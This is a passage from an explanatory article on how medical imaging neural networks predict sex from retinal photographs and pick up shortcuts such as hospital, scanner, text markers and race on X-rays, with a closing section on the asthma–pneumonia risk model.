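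*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from a Swiss eye clinic regardless of the patient's disease or the image quality, and reported an AUC of 0.80. The researchers trained their network on 102,720 photographs, fewer than Korot but still many, so the amount of data probably explains only part of the gap. The photographs also showed different parts of the retina. When the researchers checked 260 randomly chosen predictions, the network was right for 145 of the 206 photographs that showed the optic disc and macula (70%), but for only 25 of the other 54 (46%), which is no better than guessing. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, a study of Southeast Asian patients, also reports the best results for photographs centred on the optic disc and the worst for those of the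 outer retina.

Poplin's team had the easier task because, as Munk and colleagues point out, its photographs all showed the centre of the retina and its patients had no other serious eye disease. It also had about ten times as many training photographs as Korot. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 from one eye and 0.95 when the two eyes' results are averaged, so some of the remaining errors seem to come from the individual photograph or eye rather than the person.

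### Measuring features that doctors can name

The first clues to what the networks use came from heat maps. In an earlier version of the Google paper, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), doctors examined 100 heat maps for predictions of sex. They agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps did not show which features of the disc or vessels the networks used.

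Korot and colleagues found another clue by accident when they gave their model 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to use. The model still identified the patient's sex correctly in 77.0% of them. The team suggests that it detects differences in brightness too subtle for people to notice. But the cue could also be something coarse, such as the general colour of the retina or the path of the large vessels, since a blurred photograph would preserve both.

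A Japanese team tried measuring such features directly. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, describe 42 measurements from each photograph. These include the angles of the main arteries and veins, the angle of the line from the disc to the fovea, and the disc's shortest diameter divided by its longest. The team also measures colour at the fovea and in eight circles around the disc, and calculates a tessellation index for each place:

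TFI = R / (R + G + B)

R, G and B are the average amounts of red, green and blue. If they are 120, 60 and 20, the index is 0.6. The index tends to be higher when the choroid's vessels show through.

The researchers combine the measurements by logistic regression. With dozens of measurements and, in their first study, only about 110 eyes, ordinary regression would fit a great deal of noise. They therefore choose the coefficients β₁ to βₚ that maximise:

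log-likelihood − λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and the second term penalises large coefficients. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The researchers test the model by cross-validation, leaving out one eye at a time.

The AUC for predicting sex was 0.78 among adults in their twenties. For people over 40 on the island of Kumejima, the reported accuracy was 80.4%, though this figure is probably also an AUC. Women tended to have a more oval optic disc, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. Men and women overlap on every measurement, so the prediction depends on combining many weak signs.

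### Covering up parts of the photograph

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, instead started by training a network on UK Biobank photographs. It classified 82.9% of test photographs correctly. Other researchers they worked with had suggested several explanations for Google's earlier result, including that Google's network was detecting traces of mascara. That would be a shortcut, since mascara is associated with being female but isn't part of the retina.

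Next they moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed at every position. If the score changes sharply when the square covers an area, the network probably uses something there. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula in about half. Both areas are well inside the eye, which makes mascara a less likely explanation.

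The researchers found no visible difference in the macula. They marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks separated men from women poorly. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed that women tended to have narrower angles between the vessels leaving the disc. Yamashita's team had reached a similar conclusion starting from known anatomy.

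The two teams disagreed about colour, probably because of how Dieck's team prepared its images. The team subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which sharpens the vessels but removes most differences in colour. When it compared networks trained on the two kinds of image, their predictions overlapped little. Different networks may therefore use different cues to predict sex.

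### Turning a model's output into hypotheses

Noticing a pattern in a model's output does not show that the pattern exists in other people's eyes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, therefore used separate photographs for finding ideas and for testing them. They worked in four stages:

1. Train a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are commoner in one sex. The AUC was 0.66 on photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another.
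2. Study the network's output and write down specific differences that might exist between men and women.
3. Test these hypotheses on 100 new photographs.
4. Retest the successful ones on another 400, correcting for the number of tests.

In the second stage they used heat maps and also altered photographs to make them look more male or more female to the network. If x is the photograph and s is the network's male score, one small step of the alteration is roughly:

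new x = x + η ∂s/∂x

The last term gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the step size. After many steps in the male direction, the photographs contained extra tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc had a sharper edge. In the female direction, the disc faded. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses, one of which was that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

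Nine hypotheses passed the first test and five passed the second. The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread among people:

| Feature of male eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
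| More vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 (failed) |

The effects shrank because a feature is more likely to pass a small test if chance has exaggerated its measured effect. Without the fourth stage, the researchers would have reported a large difference in optic disc size that may not exist.

Even the second test somewhat overstates the certainty of the results. It treated all 500 photographs as independent, but they came from 367 people, some of whom supplied photographs of both eyes. Two of the five features only just passed. The darker area around the disc in men is more believable because Yamashita's team found a similar colour difference in Japanese eyes by a different method.

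Delavari and colleagues also criticise Yamashita's team for testing about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. This is a fair objection to claims about any single measurement. It matters less for the AUC of 0.78, because the model was predicting the sex of people it had not been fitted to.

### Teaching people to tell the difference

Delavari's team then tried to teach its findings to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and chose the male one. They then read a short presentation on the new features, practised on 50 pairs with the right answer shown after each, and took the test again without feedback. The training lasted about 15 minutes.

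| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups were guessing before training. Afterwards they chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals take years to master. In an earlier experiment, beginners who received a simple description of the crucial feature soon sorted chicks as well as professionals did. Finding the feature may therefore be harder than learning to see it.

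It is less clear that the participants learned the five features. An effect size d corresponds to an AUC of:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. This formula assumes that the measurement follows a normal distribution with the same spread in men and women. For the strongest feature, with an effect size of 0.30, the AUC is 0.58, so somebody who used it perfectly would choose correctly in 58% of pairs. Combining all five as if they were independent gives an effect size of about 0.55 and a score of 65%. They are far from independent, since vessels with more branching points also have more branches, so the real limit should be lower. Yet the participants scored 66%.

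They may have judged the vessels better than the software measured them, or the test pairs may have been unusually clear. But they may have picked up something else from the 50 practice pairs. Testing a third group that practised with feedback but never read the presentation would show how much the discovered features contributed.

Dieck's team had less success with an online quiz. Participants learned about the angle between the vessels, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then classified 50 more one at a time. Their average score was 54%. Judging single photographs is harder than comparing two, but this explains little of the gap, because 54% on single photographs corresponds to only about 56% on pairs. The best participants scored around 70%, but about 210 people took the quiz, and the luckiest would probably have scored close to 70% even if everyone had guessed.

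### How much of the accuracy people can account for

The percentage correct on pairs is directly comparable with the AUC, which is also a share of correctly ranked pairs. On that scale, the results are:

| Who or what judged the photographs | AUC or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 0.93 |
| Measurements of Yamashita and colleagues | about 0.80 |
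| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| People trained by Delavari and colleagues | 0.66 |
| People who took Dieck's quiz | about 0.56 |
| Ophthalmologists before training | 0.52 |

Delavari and colleagues note that their trained participants did about as well as the network, which they consider consistent with the idea that people absorbed everything the researchers had learned from it. But people and the network could reach similar scores using different cues. The network was also weak. It was trained on 3,306 photographs and may well have missed most of what Google's network uses.

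Measurements made by people predict sex better than the trained participants did. Their AUC of 0.80 is about 64% of the way from guessing to 0.97, while the trained participants got about a third of the way. This comparison is rough because the teams tested different populations and Yamashita's team left out eyes that were hard to measure. A fair comparison would apply the measurements and a strong network to the same photographs.

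A study would also have to check whether the network uses features such as vessel angles and colour at all. Researchers could test this by comparing men only with other men, since any two methods that detect sex will agree when men and women are pooled. If the network relies on these features, men whose measurements look more feminine should also get more feminine scores from it. Dieck's team has one discouraging result of this kind, which is that the photographs people classified correctly with most confidence were not noticeably the ones on which the network was most confident.

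Much of the cue therefore remains unidentified. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), a more recent paper on the Kumejima population, still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

### From a cue to a mechanism

Suppose that narrow vessel angles really are part of the cue. Somebody still has to explain why women have them.

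Dieck's team tested one possible mechanism. Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell, and which one is inactive varies from cell to cell. This might create a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so a network that relied on it should classify them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from these patients as female. The team therefore rejected the hypothesis without needing to know which feature the network was using.

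Eye size is a more obvious candidate, since men on average have longer eyes. Yamashita and colleagues compared their sex score with eye length in 1,653 people. Within each sex, people with longer eyes had slightly more masculine scores, but the correlations were only 0.12 for men and 0.13 for women, so eye length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores within each sex. Height had a correlation of 0.40 with masculine scores when the researchers pooled men and women, but almost none within either sex, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the difference between men and women.

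Eye length also predicts the opposite of the sex difference seen in one of the main features. According to Yamashita and colleagues, the vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes, yet women have shorter eyes and vessels that lie closer to the fovea. Eye shape may explain this better. Dieck and colleagues cite a study that found women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball than men's, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together. Researchers could test this by scanning the eyes of people whose photographs a network has scored and checking whether shape predicts the score within each sex.

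Hormones could also play a part. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, photographed 109 children every year. Their measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.56 at age eight and a half, 0.46 a year later, then 0.66, and finally 0.73 at eleven and a half. They suggest that the differences appear with puberty. The timing fits, although with so few children the first two results are hard to distinguish from guessing or from each other. A neural network might also separate younger children by features that nobody has measured.

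Some cues may depend on who happened to be in the dataset. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that a network gave more masculine scores when the choroid's vessels were more visible. This agrees with the stronger tessellation that Yamashita's team found in young men, but earlier research had suggested the opposite. A panel of experts thought that the men and women in the data might have differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. If so, the researchers correctly identified a cue the model uses but learned nothing general about male eyes from it.

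Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that people can extract causal mechanisms from models by combining explanations with causal reasoning. The Turner syndrome test is a good example of causal reasoning, but such tests are rare in retinal research, which has mostly produced correlations.

### Applying the method to diabetic eye disease

A cue for sex is medically useful if it reveals that a disease develops differently in men and women. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues looked for such a difference in patients whose diabetes had damaged their retinas (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025). They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar control and severity of eye disease, then trained two networks to predict sex. The networks' AUCs were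 0.72 and 0.75.

In correctly classified photographs, the heat maps highlighted the macula for women, and the optic disc and outer vessels for men. The researchers hypothesise that women with the disease may have a higher risk of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision, while men may be more likely to develop its most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow. The heat maps give this hypothesis little support because they do not show whether the networks responded to swelling, new vessels or ordinary anatomy.

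This study also stops after the second of the four stages in the researchers' earlier work. Its photographs cannot easily show which sex develops the advanced form more often, because the researchers chose men and women with similar severity. But doctors already record both complications, so another team could follow a large group of patients with diabetes and count how often each occurs. If women did develop more macular oedema, doctors could use that result without using the network.

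## X-ray models that picked up the hospital, the scanner and the patient's race

Networks that estimate sex from the retina seem to use something in the eye, but some networks built to find disease on X-rays have used things outside the patient's body, such as the metal letter a technician puts at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. These networks did very well on held-out data, and only other kinds of tests revealed the problem.

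### How a shortcut passes the usual test

Suppose two hospitals supply X-rays for training a pneumonia model. One treats many seriously ill patients, and a third of its X-rays show pneumonia, while almost none of the other hospital's do. The hospitals also use different scanners and mark their X-rays with different metal letters. During training, the network can lower its error by learning what pneumonia looks like, which is a faint shadow that varies from patient to patient. It can also lower its error by learning to recognise the first hospital's letter. Nothing in the training favours the shadow, and the letter is easier to learn because it looks the same on every image from that hospital.

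Researchers usually test such a model on a random share set aside from the same collection of X-rays. The letter is as closely associated with pneumonia in the test images as in the training images, so a network that has learned to use the letter scores higher. Developers also commonly stop training when results on held-out images stop improving, so they may keep the version that makes the best use of the shortcut.

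### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which doctors order for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

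The researchers trained a network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together and tested it on new images:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

It may seem odd that the network did better on the pooled images than on either half of them. But most of the pairs that the AUC compares in the pooled set match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthier one from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. If it used nothing else, its AUC would be:

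AUC = ½ + (a − b) / 2

Here a is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other images that do. In the pooled test set, a is about 0.92 and b about 0.20, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a model that ranked patients by hospital without using the images.

The network could certainly have recognised the hospital. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal letters were a strong clue, but covering them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

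Zech and colleagues emphasise the network's fall in AUC from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is no worse than the network's results within Mount Sinai or NIH, so the network may have been no worse at detecting pneumonia there. The 0.931 did not measure how well it detected pneumonia. The external test exposed the shortcut, but the researchers could have found it without outside data by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital. With the cut-off set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network cleared 71% of the other patients in the pooled set, but only 23% in Indiana with a similar cut-off.

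In a second experiment, the researchers took 10,000 patients each from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, while changing how the cases were divided between the two:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital was correlated with the disease, the better the network did in the pooled test and the worse it did elsewhere. The same happened, less strongly, when NIH had most of the cases. This suggests that when a network can lower its error by recognising the hospital, it may learn less about pneumonia as well as getting an inflated score. However, the Indiana data included only 39 cases, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

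The same problem existed within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

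### Hip fractures after matching

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examines shortcuts inside one health system, where external validation may be impossible or irrelevant. The researchers used about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict 20 things from the images: fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 about how the hospital had handled the scan. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 1.00 for the model of scanner.

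Many of these facts are correlated with fracture. For example, a doctor who suspects a fracture may order an urgent scan, and the patient may go to a particular department with its own machine. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, considerably better than the image did, and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction. Some of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from picking up signs that a doctor already suspected a fracture.

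Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets by pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with the most similar one that didn't, using more and more variables to judge similarity. If both patients are the same age and were scanned on the same kind of machine, a network can't use age or machine to tell them apart, but it can still use the fracture if it can detect it.

| Variables used for matching | AUC for fracture |
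|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts, including weight for height, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| All patient facts and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so it had apparently learned nothing useful about broken bones.

The matched test is strict, but it does not make every model fail. When the researchers applied it to a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues in Australia, the AUC stayed at 0.99, although the test was somewhat easier there because fewer variables were available for matching. Gale's network also had a better chance of detecting fractures. It had about twice as many training images, a higher fracture rate, and an additional network that cropped each picture to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. Badgeley's team shrank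 whole X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have removed much of the fine detail, and retrained only the last stage of a network originally built for everyday photographs. Badgeley's result is therefore a poor guide to how well neural networks can detect fractures, but the comparison is much better evidence that matched testing is useful, since it separated a model that used shortcuts from one that apparently did not.

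The result for age and sex is the worrying one, because a careful researcher might well have matched patients on those two variables, seen the AUC fall from 0.77 to 0.76, and concluded that the model was sound. Matching can check only the variables that somebody has recorded and thought to include, and Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public X-ray collections lack scanner and hospital data.

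Badgeley and colleagues also describe a problem for doctors who use the score. Suppose a patient's age doubles the odds of a fracture and the network has already detected that age from the image. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence and then adjusts for age counts age twice. In a simulation, combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model trained on both reached 0.86. The loss is small, but a real doctor could do worse because she can't tell which facts the score already includes. Badgeley and colleagues think that if a model acts without a doctor, it doesn't matter whether anyone knows that it uses such variables. That seems too relaxed, because the hospital could replace its scanners or change which patients it sends to which department.

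### COVID-19 and the marks at the edge of the image

In 2020, researchers hurried to build networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many of them took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so every difference between the collections was also a difference between sick and healthy patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach to see what such networks learn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021).

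Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cut from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain and seemed a fairer test, since the same research team had published both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
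|---|---|---|
| Publication figures and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over chance when it was tested on the other dataset, and the second lost more. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so mild cases with clear lungs don't explain it.

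The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cue, so DeGrave and colleagues examined the networks themselves. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the metal letters, arrows that authors had drawn on their figures, the corners of the image and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different letters and borders.

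Finally, they edited images by hand. In one test they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network gives its result as log odds, L, which convert to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The network gave the negative X-ray about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 (L = −13.86). Replacing its letter with the one from the positive image raised the probability to about 50% (L = −0.01). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The reverse letter swap lowered the positive X-ray's probability only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners also raised the odds several hundredfold, though the probability stayed below 1%. These results from individual images prove that the network could use such cues, but not how often the cues decided a result.

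DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They argue that even the external AUC of 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets, and both contained some of the same differences in how patients were positioned. If more of the positive patients were men in both datasets, for instance, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. The suspicion is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the 0.76 comes from such cues.

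Most of the remedies DeGrave and Janizek suggest concern the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts in advance. Janizek says that changing the network's design had little effect, while collecting better data had a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this. Its researchers built networks that respond only to a particular kind of shortcut and tested four COVID-19 datasets with them. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. These networks detect only the shortcuts they are designed for, so finding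 none doesn't rule out others.

### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a network can produce a result that makes no medical sense. According to Dartmouth Health, where the study was based, they used knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis research project to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many people avoided each. If 73% avoided beer, for example, a model that predicted everyone did would be 73% accurate.

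The clinic is one possible shortcut. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes differed considerably between the clinical centres in their X-ray data, and eating habits could easily differ too. Knees and diet may well be connected indirectly, although ZME Science says there is no connection. Men have larger knees than women, and if they also drink more beer, a network that detects sex would predict beer drinking better than chance. Because the network would be using a stable feature of the body, its predictions might also hold in other cities, even though it would not have detected any effect of beer on the knee.

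Neither external validation nor matching exposed this model. The researchers had deliberately chosen an idea that everyone knew was absurd. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) points out that the predictions came with heat maps, which would presumably have looked like an explanation if the label had been a disease. People can't use common sense in the same way to judge a network that is said to detect Parkinson's disease from a sleeper's breathing, because a link between the two is neither absurd nor well understood.

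### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a scan, which most radiologists assume they cannot do themselves. The paper defines race as a social category and uses patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also did well on datasets they had not been trained on.

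The researchers then tried to explain the result. For several possible cues, they trained a simple model on that cue alone:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

None identified race nearly as well as the networks, which did just as well for patients whose X-rays showed no disease, for both sexes, and for different age groups. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers removed bone density information from the images, but the AUC for identifying Black patients stayed around 0.95. Restricting the data to one hospital and one type of equipment also made little difference.

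The researchers then tried to find the cue by damaging the images. Removing any one of nine squares from a chest X-ray had little effect, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Covering the areas that heat maps had marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels, which are too coarse for anyone to recognise a chest.

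The researchers also used filters to separate coarse structure from fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Accuracy fell substantially under the low-pass filter only when the image was badly degraded, and the networks still did well on high-pass images in which a person could see no anatomy. The information about race is therefore spread over most of the picture and present at both scales, which would make it very difficult to remove.

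Gichoya and colleagues say they could not find the cue, and their result does not prove a hidden biological difference. The models could still be using body shape, which an X-ray shows in far more detail than body mass index does. They could also be combining many weak cues, as people do when they predict sex from measurements of the retina. The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that result did not carry over well to other institutions. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success with race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

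The way hospitals take X-rays explains part of how networks can predict race from them. Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings used to acquire and process chest X-rays influence these predictions. Correcting for differences in the settings also reduced a known gap between groups in missed diagnoses. This explanation is somewhat hard to reconcile with the high accuracy Gichoya's team found on single machines.

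A network that can recognise race is not necessarily harmful, because it may not use race to diagnose disease. The concern is that it may make more errors for some groups than for others. Gichoya and colleagues describe earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and others, in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. An overall figure can hide this gap. Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of 900 sick patients in one group and 60% of 100 in another. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, although it misses four in ten sick patients in the smaller group.

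In another 2024 study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined whether the two findings are connected. They found that disease models use demographic shortcuts, and that models that encode less demographic information often have more equal error rates across demographic groups at new hospitals. Training methods that equalised error rates at the original hospital did not reliably do so elsewhere. A hospital that buys such a model therefore has to check the error rates for each group among its own patients, even if the developer has already done this.

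### Whether better tests would have been enough

DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not use a model until someone has examined what it relies on. The COVID-19 networks had almost perfect scores, and outside data may contain the same shortcuts as the original data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. A network could learn to detect the tube. It would do well at hospitals all over the world, because they all use tubes, but it would miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need the diagnosis. A radiologist who saw a heat map highlight the tube would understand the problem immediately.

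The opposing view is that these models looked accurate only because researchers tested them badly. Testing the collapsed-lung network on patients without tubes would reveal its reliance on tubes without a heat map, just as testing the breathing model on untreated patients could reveal whether it depends on drugs. Tsue (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, similarly recommends reporting results separately for each group of images and balancing the rate of cancer between groups so that the source of an image is no longer a clue. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, link networks' failures on other scanners and populations to fragile cues such as a text label added to the image.

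The pneumonia and hip fracture studies mostly support this second view. Separate AUCs for each hospital would have revealed the pneumonia shortcut, and matching patients did reveal the hip fracture one. Neither method requires knowing how the network reaches its score. In the COVID-19 study, the external test also exposed a problem before anyone looked at a heat map. Researchers then found the particular cues by inspecting the network, which is valuable because they can't match patients or edit images without some idea of what to look for. But they can also get that idea in other ways. Zech's team discovered the inverted colours by looking at X-rays, and a technician at the hospital could have told them about the two kinds of machine.

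Inspecting a model can also give false reassurance. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers covered different parts of medical images and tested networks on them. For chest X-rays, the AUCs gave strong evidence that the networks were using irrelevant areas. For glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, the AUCs showed no sign of a shortcut. The researchers warn that their explanation method, like heat maps in general, could not show whether there was one either, so masking and the explanation method could both miss a shortcut inside the right region.

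Making controlled edits to the image is more informative because it tests a specific suspicion. If researchers alter something other than the signs of pneumonia and the network's pneumonia score changes, the network is using a cue it should not. DeGrave's team did this by moving letters between X-rays. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a model that generates altered chest X-rays so that researchers can look for shortcuts and correct them on a larger scale. The edits must be clean, because a generated image may contain faint artefacts, and the network may respond to those instead of the intended change.

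### Shortcuts in foundation models

Developers of imaging models increasingly start with a foundation model, as SleepFM's did, and train a small network for each disease on the list of numbers it produces. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for finding shortcuts in these lists, warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many later tasks. If the numbers identify the scanner, every disease network built on them can use the scanner as a cue, including networks made by people who have never seen the original training images. The same could happen with sleep recordings if SleepFM's numbers carry information about the recording equipment.

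Researchers can check for this by fitting a simple model to predict the scanner, or the patient's race, from the numbers. If the model fails, the later networks probably can't make much use of that information either. If it succeeds, they could use the information, but researchers still don't know whether they do. A network for pneumonia might use the scanner while one for hip fractures does not, depending on which patients each scanner was used for. Developers would therefore have to repeat Badgeley's matched test for each disease. The test requires records of the scanner and department, which many public image collections do not include.

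## Asthma and pneumonia: an accurate prediction that is unsafe to act on

A model can avoid shortcuts, predict correctly and still be dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The models used a real fact about the patient, a history of asthma, and correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. But doctors who relied on that prediction could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

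### How the researchers found the pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and let low-risk ones recover at home. This would save money and could be safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but they led by only about 0.02 on another. A third method produced if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the records, although any doctor would find it absurd. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients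 in general.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to repair this, such as removing asthma from the data or retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more about patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive such intensive treatment that a network would learn to score them as low risk. The researchers therefore kept the networks out of a planned clinical trial and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

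### An interpretable model that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which contains 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up separate contributions to the risk:

log odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + g(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, changes the risk. Each g does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The model had 56 such terms, and a doctor can inspect each one as a graph.

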